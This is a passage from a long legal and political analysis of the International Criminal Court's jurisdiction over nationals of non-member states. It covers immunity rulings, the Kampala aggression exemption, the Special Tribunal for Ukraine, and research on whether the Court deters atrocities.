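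They also disagree about Nuremberg, where the four Allied powers tried German leaders after the Second World War. Morris says that the Allies had taken over Germany's government and so consented on its behalf. Scharf says that no German state existed to give consent, and that the Allies pooled powers each already held. The judgment supports both readings. The judges based the tribunal on the Allies' authority over occupied Germany, but they also wrote that the Allies had "done together what any one of them might have done singly". The UN tribunals of the 1990s do not help either side much, because the Security Council created them using its power to bind all states.

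A closer precedent came after Morris wrote. In 2002 the UN and Sierra Leone created the Special Court for Sierra Leone by treaty. The Security Council had asked for the court but did not use its binding powers. In 2012 the court convicted Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, for his part in crimes in Sierra Leone. Liberia had not joined the treaty, and in 2003 it had tried to challenge the indictment at the International Court of Justice. An international court thus tried a foreigner based on the consent of the state where the crimes took place, much as the ICC would try N's soldier. The match is imperfect because a later Liberian government helped bring Taylor to trial.

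Morris also worries about abuse. She imagines that France arrests an American for a crime in France and then gives the case to Libya, which wants to use it to bargain with the United States. The United States would surely have a right to object, since Libya had no connection with the crime. She admits that a court with at least sixty members is harder to misuse, but thinks it could still be misused if the world split into rival blocs. She then compares P's right to try the soldier with a right under a contract, which the holder can usually transfer unless doing so makes the other party materially worse off. She thinks N would be worse off because it would lose the chance to settle the matter with P by diplomacy.

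The comparison with contracts assumes that N had a legal interest in P's choice of court. N may prefer P's courts because N can put pressure on P's government, but international law does not normally protect that kind of advantage. Morris herself says that contract law has no force here and offers only a way to think about the problem.

Sadat, a law professor who advised the ICC's Prosecutor for ten years, would drop delegation altogether. In her view, states create an international court to do things their national courts cannot, rather than giving it part of their own power. They let the International Court of Justice decide disputes between governments, for example. Her theory makes it easier to explain why the ICC is more than an additional court for P. It does less to answer N, though, because the International Court of Justice has power only over states that have accepted it. Delegation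 remains the usual explanation of the ICC's power. 9BR Chambers (2019), a group of London barristers, noted in a submission to the Prosecutor's office that the office has relied on it.

### Would the Court be judging N in its absence?

N has another argument, based on a case about stolen gold. In 1943 German troops in Rome seized gold that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war Italy claimed the gold as compensation, because Albania had nationalised the bank, which had been mostly Italian-owned. Italy sued Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold, at the International Court of Justice. In 1954 the judges refused to decide the claim because they would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

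Under the Monetary Gold principle, the International Court of Justice will not decide a case if an absent state's rights or duties are the very subject of the decision. In 1995 it declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, because it could not rule against Australia without first ruling on Indonesia's occupation of the territory. But the court does hear some cases that affect an absent state. In 1992 it let Nauru sue Australia for damage from phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island jointly with Australia.

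How far the principle would help N depends on the charge. To convict the soldier of killing a prisoner, the ICC would have to find that an armed conflict existed and that he killed someone in his custody. It would not normally have to decide whether N broke the law, but if he pleaded that he had followed orders, the judges might have to decide whether the orders were lawful. A charge of crimes against humanity comes closer to requiring a judgment on N's conduct, because the policy that the prosecution must prove could be N's own. Aggression comes closest, since nobody can commit it unless a state has used force illegally.

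Even then, the judgment would not bind N. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a finding about an individual does not affect the responsibility of any state, so the judgment would not require N to compensate anyone. Akande relied on this separation between individuals and states in 2003. An ICC chamber took the same view in a 2021 ruling on Palestine, saying that the Court had no power over states and so could not decide disputes between them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also found repeatedly that Serbia or Croatia had taken part in the war in Bosnia, though neither state was on trial.

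This is a good answer on the law, but it will not satisfy N's government, because a conviction for following N's orders would embarrass N whether or not the judgment bound it. The Monetary Gold principle prevents a court from settling a state's legal position without that state's consent, but it does not protect the state's reputation.

### What if P has already given up the right to try him?

When N stations troops in P, the two governments usually sign a status-of-forces agreement. Many of these agreements divide the right to prosecute between the two states. Under NATO's 1951 agreement, the sending state has the first right to prosecute offences committed on official duty, and the host has it for most others. Some agreements give the sending state exclusive jurisdiction. The United States obtained this over its personnel in Afghanistan before Afghanistan joined the ICC, according to the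 Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank.

Newton, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, argues in the 2016 article *How the International Criminal Court threatens treaty norms* that existing treaties on jurisdiction seriously limit the Court. If the Court's power comes from a member state, he reasons, that state cannot give it a right the state has already signed away. He concludes that the ICC cannot override such treaties, and that trying to do so would breach the Vienna Convention. Israel makes the same kind of argument about Palestine. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s bar Palestinian courts from trying Israelis, so, on this view, Palestine could not give the ICC power to try them.

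The Court's defenders distinguish between having a power and using it. P's law still forbids murder on P's soil, and the soldier still breaks that law. P has only promised N not to prosecute him. If N waived the promise, P could try him without passing any new law, which suggests that P never lost the power.

The Rome Statute seems to follow this distinction. Article 98, which protects such agreements, limits the Court's requests for surrender but not its jurisdiction. If an agreement between N and P could remove jurisdiction, the negotiators would have had less need for Article 98. P might have to let the soldier go, but another member that had no such agreement with N could arrest him if he travelled there.

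The ICC's judges have not finally settled the question. When the Appeals Chamber authorised the Afghanistan investigation in March 2020, it left the effect of the American agreements to be decided at a later stage, and the 2021 ruling on Palestine did much the same with the Oslo Accords. Newton's argument is strongest if P gave up all jurisdiction before it joined the Court. The argument is much weaker if P joined first, because P had then already accepted the Court's power when it made its promise to N.

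### How far does P's territory reach?

Suppose the soldier stays in N and fires a shell across the border, killing a farmer in P. Article 12 covers crimes where "the conduct in question occurred" on a member's territory, but the soldier acted entirely in N.

The ICC faced a harder version of this problem after August 2017, when Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mainly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, which is a member of the Court. The soldiers committed the killings and rapes inside Myanmar, which is not a member, so the Court had no jurisdiction over those crimes. The Prosecutor therefore asked the judges whether the Court had jurisdiction over deportation, which means forcing people across an international border.

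On 6 September 2018 a Pre-Trial Chamber ruled that the Court could act if at least one element of a crime, or part of it, took place on a member's territory. According to JURIST's *Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court Over Non-party States* (2021), the judges called deportation "inherently transboundary". The victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member, so part of the crime had happened there. The same reasoning could cover persecution if it consisted of driving people over the border because of their ethnicity or religion. One judge dissented, mainly because he thought it was too early for a ruling.

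A different chamber authorised a full investigation on 14 November 2019. Its judges found that many states claim jurisdiction over cross-border crimes when only part of the crime takes place on their territory, and concluded that the members had meant to give the ICC the same reach. They also said that for some crimes the conduct includes its result, such as the victim's death in a killing, and on that reading the Court could try the soldier who fired the shell.

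The victims' crossing into Bangladesh was part of the crime even though the soldiers who expelled them stayed in Myanmar, because the soldiers forced them to cross and there would have been no deportation without the crossing. The Lotus judges had reasoned similarly when they treated a death aboard a Turkish ship as if it had happened in Turkey. The rulings do not let the Court try a murder as a separate crime if it began and ended inside Myanmar.

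Some states go further and claim jurisdiction over acts abroad that merely have harmful effects at home. Scharf suggested in 2001 that this "effects" doctrine would let Sudan claim jurisdiction over officials in Washington who had ordered a strike on its soil. The two ICC rulings relied on more than effects, because part of the crime itself had taken place in Bangladesh. So they would offer only limited support for an AI agreement that claimed authority over foreign developers because its members had been harmed.

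### Serving heads of state

Now suppose N's president gave the order to shoot prisoners, and he later visits P. Under customary law, other countries may not arrest or try a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister, even for war crimes. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2002, after a Belgian judge issued a warrant for the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The protection belongs to the state, so only N can waive it.

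The delegation argument helps the ICC's case for trying the soldier but weakens its case for trying the president. P's courts could try the soldier but not the president, so if the Court has only the powers that P could use itself, it seems to need N's waiver before it can try the president. The rule that treaties cannot bind non-members also matters more in the president's case. N had no right to stop P from trying the soldier, but it does have a right to stop P from trying its president, and P cannot cancel that right by signing a treaty with other states.

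The Rome Statute has two articles on immunity, and they are hard to reconcile. Under Article 27, immunity does not prevent the Court from trying anyone. Under Article 98, the Court may not ask a member to surrender a person if doing so would breach another state's immunity, unless that state agrees. Members have accepted Article 27, so they can hardly claim immunity against one another in the Court's cases. On one reading of the two articles, the Court may try a non-member's president if he comes into its custody, but may not ask a member state to arrest him.

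The Appeals Chamber rejected that reading on 6 May 2019. Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, had attended a summit in Jordan in March 2017 while the Court had warrants out for him. Jordan, a member, did not arrest him, and all five appeal judges found that it should have. They said that no rule of customary law had ever given heads of state immunity from international courts, and that a member arresting someone for the ICC acts on the Court's behalf, not its own. They also found that al-Bashir had no immunity because the Security Council had referred the situation in Darfur to the Court and ordered Sudan, which was not a member, to cooperate.

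Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia, a member of the Court, in September 2024 despite the Court's warrant for his arrest. The Security Council had never referred Ukraine to the Court, and Russia had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. On 24 October, a Pre-Trial Chamber nonetheless found that Mongolia had broken its duty to arrest him. It said that Russia did not need to waive his immunity, and it read Article 98 too narrowly for the article to protect him.

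Critics of the 2019 judgment say that the appeal judges should have asked whether states had accepted an exception to the long-established rule that protects leaders from arrest by foreign police. The judges instead looked for a rule that gives leaders immunity from international courts, and found none. The critics say the rule on foreign police still mattered because Jordanian police would have made the arrest. If the Court did not have to show an exception, they argue, any two governments could sign a treaty, call the result an international court and arrest a third country's president. Akande, who defends the Court's jurisdiction over N's soldier, also criticised the judgment.

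The judges had some support for their position. In its 2002 ruling, the International Court of Justice said that serving ministers could face "certain international criminal courts, where they have jurisdiction", and it named the ICC. The Sierra Leone court held in 2004 that Taylor had no immunity, even though he was president when he was indicted. But the International Court of Justice made its 2002 remark only in passing, and did not explain when an international court has jurisdiction or whether another state may make the arrest.

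The ICC's chambers had also changed their reasons for denying al-Bashir immunity. One relied on customary law in 2011, another relied on the Security Council's resolution in 2014, and the appeal judges returned to custom in 2019. The Mongolian ruling is the weaker of the two recent ones because it relies only on the disputed view of custom. Some members do not accept that view. In November 2024 France said that Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the Court had just issued a warrant, had immunity because Israel was not a member.

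### How much of the American objection survives?

The United States has supported an ICC investigation that conflicts with its own objection to trying a non-member's soldiers without that state's agreement. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Washington began to cooperate with the Court's investigation into Russian crimes, as Wheeler describes. Russia was not a member, and the Court's power over Russian soldiers came from Ukraine's consent. Under the US objection, the Court would have needed Russia's agreement to try them.

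Scheffer later urged the United States to ratify the Rome Statute, which suggests that he no longer thought his 1999 objection was a good enough reason to stay out. This does not prove the objection wrong, because a state that ratifies gives the consent he had said was missing.

The objection is weak in the soldier's case. P can try him, N acquires no duty, and Morris found no rule that forbids P from letting an international court do so. The objection is stronger if P had given N exclusive jurisdiction before joining the Court, a point the judges have not yet decided. It is strongest for N's serving president, because N has a right of its own under customary law. The only courts that have clearly said this right does not hold against a court created by treaty are the ICC and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, and both were ruling on their own powers.

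## What happened where the treaty does exempt non-members?

Since 1998 the United States has asked that the Court not try a non-member's citizens without their government's agreement or a Security Council referral. At a 2010 conference in Kampala, Uganda, the members granted most of this, but only for the crime of aggression, by writing an exemption for non-members into the Rome Statute. As a result, the Court can charge Russians with war crimes in Ukraine but not with the invasion, and a group of mostly European governments is setting up a separate tribunal to prosecute the invasion. Even with the exemption, the United States did not accept the rest of the treaty.

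### Why Rome left the crime undefined

Aggression is the crime of taking a country into an illegal war, whereas war crimes concern how the war is fought. Under the definition adopted in Kampala, only a person who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression. He must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed an act of aggression, which means the use of armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter. The definition's examples, taken from a 1974 General Assembly resolution, include invasion, bombardment, the blockade of ports and the sending of irregular fighters. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale, a test meant to exclude border skirmishes.

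The delegates in Rome put off defining the crime of aggression, and they had little recent law to build on. No court had tried anyone for it since the trials of German and Japanese leaders in the 1940s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Criminal Court and the Rome Statute*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress. The UN Charter also makes the Security Council responsible for determining whether a state has committed aggression, and the Council's permanent members did not want a court to decide that without them. After Rome, a working group of member states and observers spent several years drafting a text. By 2010 the definition had wide support, but governments still disagreed about whose leaders the Court could try.

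### What the United States obtained in Kampala

The conference ran from 31 May to 11 June 2010. The United States could speak there as an observer but could not vote. It had stayed away from the members' meetings until November 2009, when the Obama administration began sending a delegation. *The Kampala Aftermath*, a Heritage Foundation analysis (Schaefer, 2010), says that the delegation wanted above all to stop the amendment or, failing that, to have the Court act only after the Security Council had found that a state had committed aggression.

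The other four permanent members also wanted the Council to decide. Most member states opposed this, because a single veto could then have blocked a case. They also argued that a court should not depend on a political body to establish part of a crime.

The other dispute was about whose consent the court needed to try a leader for aggression. Many delegations thought the attacked state's consent should be enough, as it is for the other three crimes. The United States and others replied that such a trial would judge the attacking state as well as its leader, an argument more convincing for aggression than for war crimes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, also warned that the definition of aggression might cover a military intervention to stop a massacre.

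The members reached a compromise by consensus as the conference ended. The United States lost on the Security Council's role. Under the new Article 15 bis, the Prosecutor must first notify the UN. If the Council makes no finding of aggression within six months, the Prosecutor may investigate with the approval of the Court's pre-trial judges.

The same article limits whose leaders the Court can try for aggression. Paragraph 4 lets a member opt out by lodging a declaration before the alleged act. For a state that is not a member, paragraph 5 excludes aggression "committed by that State's nationals or on its territory". Neither limit applies when the Security Council refers a situation.

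Paragraph 5 can also hurt non-members. It prevents the Court from trying an American president who attacks a member state, but it also prevents the Court from trying a member's leaders if they invade a small country outside the treaty.

The American delegation obtained two other safeguards. The members attached interpretive notes that limit aggression to the most serious and dangerous illegal uses of force. They also postponed the Court's jurisdiction over aggression until at least 2017, and made it depend on 30 ratifications and a further decision by the members. Schaefer credits the Americans with winning these limits by working with other worried governments, especially the other permanent members. That is plausible, but Britain and France, as members of the Court, had their own reasons to want an opt-out.

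In December 2017 the members decided to activate the Court's jurisdiction over aggression from 17 July 2018, but narrowed it further. They confirmed that, without a Security Council referral, the Court would not try aggression committed by nationals of a member that had not ratified the amendments, or on that member's territory. Without such a referral, therefore, both the attacker and the victim must have ratified, and the attacker must not have opted out. By July 2025, 49 of the 125 members had ratified, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council, and the Court had not opened any investigation into aggression.

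### What the exemption means for Ukraine

Ukraine was not a member when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, but it had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by declaration. This let the Court prosecute war crimes on Ukrainian territory, and it has issued a warrant for Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The Court still cannot prosecute Russians for aggression because, as Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine*, paragraph 5 expressly overrides the territorial rule. Ukraine became a member on 1 January 2025, but that did not change this because Russia is still outside the treaty. The Security Council could refer the invasion to the Court, but Russia can veto that.

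War crimes charges cannot fully replace a charge of aggression. To convict Putin over the deportations, the Prosecutor must connect him with what happened to particular children, whereas an aggression case would centre on the decision to invade. War crimes charges also leave out many of the war's victims, because Russian forces killed many Ukrainian soldiers in ordinary combat. Those killings are generally not war crimes, although the soldiers would not have died if Russia had not invaded.

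### A separate tribunal

On 25 June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, agreed to create the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. Its statute repeats the Kampala definition and bases the tribunal's power on "the territorial jurisdiction of Ukraine". For this one war, its founders therefore relied on the attacked state's authority to try the leaders of a state that had not consented, which the ICC's members had refused to do in general.

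They were more cautious about immunity. Under Article 23(5), the tribunal cannot confirm an indictment against a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister until he leaves office or the immunity is waived. *The Strongman's Clause* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that a tribunal for those most responsible should not protect rulers who may never give up power. Quénivet (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities*, argues that the rules comply with the International Court of Justice's 2002 judgment on serving ministers. The clause is legally safer because the ICC's own position on immunity is so disputed, but it prevents the tribunal from trying Putin while he is president.

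Officials who hold none of the three protected offices could still face charges. The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister also wants to see two such officials before the tribunal: Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. Russia is unlikely to hand them over, so the tribunal may have to try them in their absence.

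At the end of November 2026 the tribunal was not yet operating. A management committee of participating states will finance it and elect its judges and prosecutor. Ukraine, 37 other countries and the European Union intend to join. The committee needs 16 of these 39 participants to complete their domestic procedures, and Ukraine became the tenth to do so when its parliament voted on 25 November. The Netherlands, the only country to offer, will host the tribunal, which should begin work in 2027.

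That date depends on money, because under the founding agreement the tribunal's first phase cannot begin until there is enough to set it up and run it for a year, with pledges for two more. The EU is paying 10 million euros for a preparatory team. But in June 2026 JusticeInfo's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* reported that more than three quarters of the states that had signed up were waiting for a precise budget before committing themselves. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, told the Kyiv Independent in *What happens if Putin never faces trial?* on 28 November that the budget would be ready within weeks.

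The tribunal's support is also mostly regional. The Council of Europe opened the management committee to all 141 states that had voted for the UN General Assembly's March 2022 resolution against the invasion. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* listed the prospective participants in May 2026, and Australia and Costa Rica were the only countries from outside Europe.

### The attempt to remove the exemption

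Two weeks after the signing, the ICC's members met in New York to review the Kampala rules, a review they had promised to hold seven years after activation. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed replacing paragraphs 4 and 5. Under their text, the Court could act if either the attacked state or the attacker had accepted its jurisdiction over aggression. A non-member could accept jurisdiction by declaration.

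| Attack, with no Security Council referral | Rules in force | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| By a non-member on a member that has ratified the amendments | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| By a member that has not ratified on one that has | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| By a member that has ratified on a non-member | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |
| By one non-member on another | No jurisdiction | Only if one of them lodges a declaration |
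| By one member that has ratified on another | Jurisdiction, unless the attacker has opted out | Jurisdiction |

The most determined opponents were members of the Court. Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025) names France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. They said the members had not reached consensus and needed more time, and some worried about changes to their domestic law. They wanted to revisit the matter after seven years, or sooner if two thirds of the members ratified the Kampala amendments.

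None of the five had ratified, so the proposal would also have exposed their own leaders to prosecution. It is hard to know how much this influenced them. Britain and France support the tribunal for Ukraine, so they evidently accept that an attacked state's authority can be enough to try the leaders of a state that has not consented. But they were not ready to accept a permanent rule that could apply to their own leaders.

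The proposal seems to have had more supporters than opponents. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a group of NGOs that campaigned for the change, says in *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* that a majority favoured it in the negotiations. The members can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, which would have taken 84 votes, but they did not vote on this one. The supporters may not have had 84 votes, and they had reason to avoid outvoting governments whose money and cooperation the Court needs.

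The practice of deciding by consensus also helped the five opposing governments in 2025. The United States had pressed for it in Kampala, and Schaefer had suggested that Washington could later use it, through friendly members, to block amendments. There is no evidence that the United States directed the 2025 resistance.

The American statement in New York was mostly about other cases. Courthouse News' *ICC punts on shoring up 'crime of aggression' prosecution* (2025) reports that Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, demanded that the Court end its investigations and warrants against the United States and Israel, and said Washington would otherwise use diplomatic, political and legal means against the Court.

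On 9 July the members adopted a compromise by consensus. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) commits them to "the aim of strengthening" the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. They will take stock at a meeting of up to two days in 2027 and consider the proposal at a special session in 2029. The exemption stays in force until then.

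### Was the exemption worth it?

The exemption reduced the conflict over aggression. American officials were broadly satisfied after Kampala, because only the Security Council could now send the Court an aggression case against an American, and the United States could veto that. Later American attacks on the Court have mainly concerned its investigations of other crimes in Afghanistan and the Palestinian territories. The exemption does not fully explain the better relations of the Obama years, though, because the administration had begun to engage with the Court before Kampala.

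The exemption did not make the United States more willing to join. Two months after the conference, Schaefer welcomed paragraph 5 but still advised against ratification, because the Court could try Americans for war crimes. He also wanted Washington to treat the exemption as a precedent for excluding non-members from every future amendment on crimes. The members had included a similar exemption in another Kampala amendment, which made it a war crime to use poison, gas or expanding bullets in civil wars. Schaefer was writing for a think tank that opposed the Court, but Obama's officials also said they would not seek ratification.

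In return, the members gave up the power to try the leaders of Russia, China and the United States for aggression without a referral that any of the three could veto. They may have had little choice if they wanted consensus. Paragraph 5 is also not the only reason Putin has avoided trial, since the Court has a warrant for him on other charges and has not obtained his arrest. But without the exemption, the Prosecutor might have been able to investigate the decision to invade from the start, with an existing staff and budget. That work is now meant for a separate tribunal, which still has no judges nearly five years after the full-scale invasion.

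## What has the Court achieved without the large powers, and has it reached their nationals?

No American, Russian or Chinese citizen has stood trial at the ICC. The Court has issued warrants for several Russians, including Putin, and for two Israeli leaders, but none of them is in custody. It has had more success against leaders of African militias and rebel groups, usually because a government was willing to hand them over. Several studies suggest the Court has made some governments less violent towards civilians, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

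### The record so far

By October 2026 the Court had opened investigations in 18 situations, including Palestine, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Its judges had issued about 60 arrest warrants by the end of 2025. Thirty-four suspects were still at large according to the Prosecutor's annual report for 2026, as summarised in TRT Haber's *UCM Savcılığı* (2026). A year earlier the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN that 33 public warrants were outstanding, according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals* (2025).

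By the end of 2025 nine people had standing convictions at the Court for war crimes or crimes against humanity. All nine were Africans convicted for what they had done in rebel groups or militias. The Court had acquitted four others, including Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire. Its detention centre held fewer than ten people. This is a small output for a court that costs about 195 million euros a year, even given how hard it is to investigate in war zones.

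The Court has struggled most against people in power, including those in member states. It charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) describes how the two men then campaigned against foreign interference, which helped them win the 2013 presidential election. The Prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, complaining that Kenya had withheld evidence, and the judges ended the case against Ruto in 2016.

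National courts are supposed to try most cases, so the Court's effect on them matters as well as its own convictions. Dancy and a colleague found that ICC investigations lead to more human rights prosecutions in the countries concerned. The Court's leadership has been a problem, however. In July 2026 its member states removed the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct.

The trial of Rodrigo Duterte could produce the Court's first conviction of a former national leader. He pleaded not guilty on 30 November 2026 to three counts of crimes against humanity, over killings in his "war on drugs" as mayor of Davao City and later as president. The charges concern more than 80 alleged murders, according to the news report *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte pleads not guilty to alleged crimes against humanity* (2026). Prosecutors present these as a sample of up to 30,000 killings, while Philippine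 agencies acknowledge 6,252 deaths. His lawyers deny that a state policy existed. A verdict is unlikely before 2028.

Duterte took the Philippines out of the Court in 2019 because of the Court's inquiry into the drug war. Leaving did not protect him, because the Court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before a withdrawal, as Infokava's *Duterte trial opens in The Hague* explains. But the Court gained custody of him only because Philippine politics changed. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate with the investigation, but then fell out with the Duterte family. Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025, four days after the judges issued the warrant.

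### Has the Court reduced atrocities?

A court that convicts few people may still save lives if it deters others. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, were the first to test this systematically. They studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. Using a database of media reports, they counted the civilians each government or rebel group deliberately killed each year. They estimated how membership of the Court affected that number, controlling for other influences such as the type of government and whether a civil war was going on.

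Where a government outside the Court would have killed 100 civilians, a member would have killed an estimated 53. The Prosecutor's activity seemed to matter too. One more investigation a year, over three years, was associated with 43 per cent fewer killings by governments. Killings also fell when states wrote the Court's crimes into their own law.

Jo and Simmons think leaders fear prosecution, but also fear that donors will cut aid and that human rights groups will turn the public against them. Their data fit this, because membership in the Court reduced killings more in countries that received more aid. If they are right, the Court has the most influence over governments that depend on others, and the large powers would be the hardest to influence.

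The main weakness of the study is that governments choose whether to join. A government that has already decided to stop killing civilians has less to fear from membership, so joining may be a sign of restraint rather than its cause. Jo and Simmons got much the same result when they compared members with similar non-members, but they could only match countries on things they could measure. They also counted the Prosecutor's actions worldwide instead of country by country, which makes the effect of those actions hard to separate from other changes in the same years. openDemocracy's *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* called the methods "shaky" in response to an earlier working paper version of the study, which put the effect of membership at 60 per cent.

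The findings on rebels have weakened since publication. The original article estimated that each additional action by the Prosecutor per year was associated with 17 per cent fewer killings by rebels. Jo and Simmons (2017) corrected an error that had duplicated some of the rebel data. The corrected figures imply a fall of about 11 per cent, which is only marginally significant. They also suggest that rebels may have killed more civilians in states that had joined the Court. The error did not affect the findings on governments.

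Other studies have found mixed results. *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (Appel 2018) found that leaders of member states commit fewer human rights abuses than leaders of non-members. But research on African civil wars reviewed by Dancy found some sign that the Court deterred rebels but not governments, the reverse of the pattern in Jo and Simmons. Another study he cites found that the Court's involvement may have worsened sexual violence by government forces.

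Evidence from individual countries also conflicts. In Kenya, joining the Court made little difference, but killings by state forces fell after the Prosecutor began to investigate. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, child recruitment and atrocities increased around the time of the rebel leader Thomas Lubanga's conviction in 2012, but violence declined after another rebel, Bosco Ntaganda, surrendered in 2013.

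Dancy's own statistics link more and longer sentences by international courts to fewer atrocities over time in the convicted people's countries. He thinks sentences work mainly by expressing a norm and only sometimes by frightening potential offenders. His finding covers international courts in general, and the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda passed far more sentences than the ICC has. The finding is therefore limited evidence that a court working without the Security Council reduces atrocities.

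*Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, 2026), a study of Venezuela, comes closer to isolating the ICC's effect. In September 2018 six countries in the Americas asked the Prosecutor to investigate Nicolás Maduro's government. The study compares weekly killings by the security forces before and after that referral. Killings by forces under national command fell by about 32 per cent, from roughly 36 a week to 24 or 25, but killings by local forces did not fall. Maduro commanded the national forces directly, so one would expect this pattern if the referral worried him or his officers.

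In December 2020 the Prosecutor concluded that Venezuelan authorities had probably committed crimes against humanity, and this time killings by the national forces did not fall. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla suggest that a threat of prosecution works while a leader can still avoid prosecution by behaving better, but that once he expects to be prosecuted anyway, his best protection is to stay in power. Their figures also allow a simpler explanation. By December 2020 the national forces were killing about seven people a week, so there was much less violence left to reduce. The 2018 estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2 to 21 fewer killings a week, and the working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

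The idea that prosecution gives leaders a reason to hold on also appears in research on civil wars. The political scientist Alyssa Prorok studied conflicts in 48 countries during the Court's first eleven years. She found no evidence that the Court's involvement helped to end them, and found that under some conditions it prolonged them. Kim (2026) argues in a working paper that legal pressure can lead rebels to attack civilians as a bargaining tactic if it closes off their other ways out of the war.

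The Court could be too weak to deter a leader from abuses and still frighten him into fighting on, although Jo and Simmons find it odd to make both criticisms. He may feel safe from arrest while he governs but expect to lose that safety when he steps down, so the threat would affect when he leaves office more than how he treats civilians. The Court has probably restrained some governments that needed foreign support, but these studies provide very little evidence about its effect on the United States, Russia or China.

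### Cases involving citizens of powerful non-members

The table shows how far each matter had gone by the end of November 2026.

| People concerned | Legal basis | Furthest step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American soldiers and CIA officers, Afghanistan | Crimes on members' territory | Investigation authorised in 2020 | No public warrants; dormant since 2021 |
| American officials, over sanctions on Venezuela | Alleged crimes on a member's territory | Preliminary examination | Closed in March 2026 |
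| Russians and South Ossetian officials, Georgia | Crimes on a member's territory | Three warrants in 2022 | Investigation over; no arrests |
| Russians, Ukraine | Crimes on Ukrainian territory, first by declaration | Warrants from 2023, including for Putin | No Russian leader arrested |
| Israeli leaders, Gaza | Crimes on the territory of Palestine, a member | Two warrants in 2024 | No arrests; warrants in force |
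| Chinese officials, treatment of Uyghurs | Alleged deportation from two members | Complaint to the Prosecutor | Declined in 2020 |

**Afghanistan.** The Prosecutor's office reported in 2016 that American soldiers appeared to have tortured or otherwise mistreated at least 61 detainees, and CIA officers at least 27. Most of the alleged abuse took place in 2003 and 2004, in Afghanistan or at secret CIA prisons in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, all members of the Court. In November 2017 Fatou Bensouda, then the Prosecutor, asked for permission to investigate these allegations along with crimes by the Taliban and by Afghan government forces.

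A Pre-Trial Chamber refused to authorise the investigation in April 2019. The judges accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe the crimes had taken place, but said an investigation would not serve the interests of justice because so much time had passed and the governments concerned were unlikely to cooperate. This reasoning would have rewarded states for refusing to help. In March 2020 the Appeals Chamber ruled that the lower judges should not have assessed the interests of justice, overturned their decision and authorised the investigation.

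Khan became Prosecutor in 2021. That September, a month after the Taliban took Kabul, he announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give other suspects lower priority. He cited the gravity of the two groups' crimes and his limited resources. The decision also removed the Court's most direct conflict with Washington, which had sanctioned Bensouda the year before. There is no proof that the sanctions influenced Khan, but they gave him an obvious reason to avoid the allegations against Americans.

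The American part of the investigation is better described as dormant, though some accounts call it closed. TRT World reported in late 2025 that the Court had never formally ended it and that the Trump administration was demanding that it do so. The Prosecutor's 2026 report does not mention the allegations against US forces. According to TRT Haber, the office has dealt with alleged crimes by "international forces" only by supporting national inquiries, such as those in Australia and Britain. The same report records that the office closed its examination of Venezuela's complaint that American sanctions were a crime against humanity.

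Georgia and Russia fought a short war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia in August 2008. Georgia was a member of the Court, whose judges authorised an investigation in January 2016. In June 2022, almost fourteen years after the war, they issued warrants for three men who had held posts in South Ossetia's administration, at least one of them a Russian citizen, over the detention and mistreatment of Georgian civilians. Nobody had been arrested when the Prosecutor ended the investigation that December.

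The Court moved much faster in Ukraine. The Prosecutor opened an investigation within days of the full-scale invasion in 2022, after dozens of members asked for one. About a year later, the judges issued the warrant for Putin and another for Maria Lvova-Belova, his commissioner for children's rights. In 2024 they issued warrants for four military leaders, including Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, over attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply.

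The Court's warrants have had some effect even without an arrest. In August 2023, Putin took part in a summit in South Africa, a member of the Court, by video instead of travelling there. He has since visited other member states without being detained, so the effect depends on the host.

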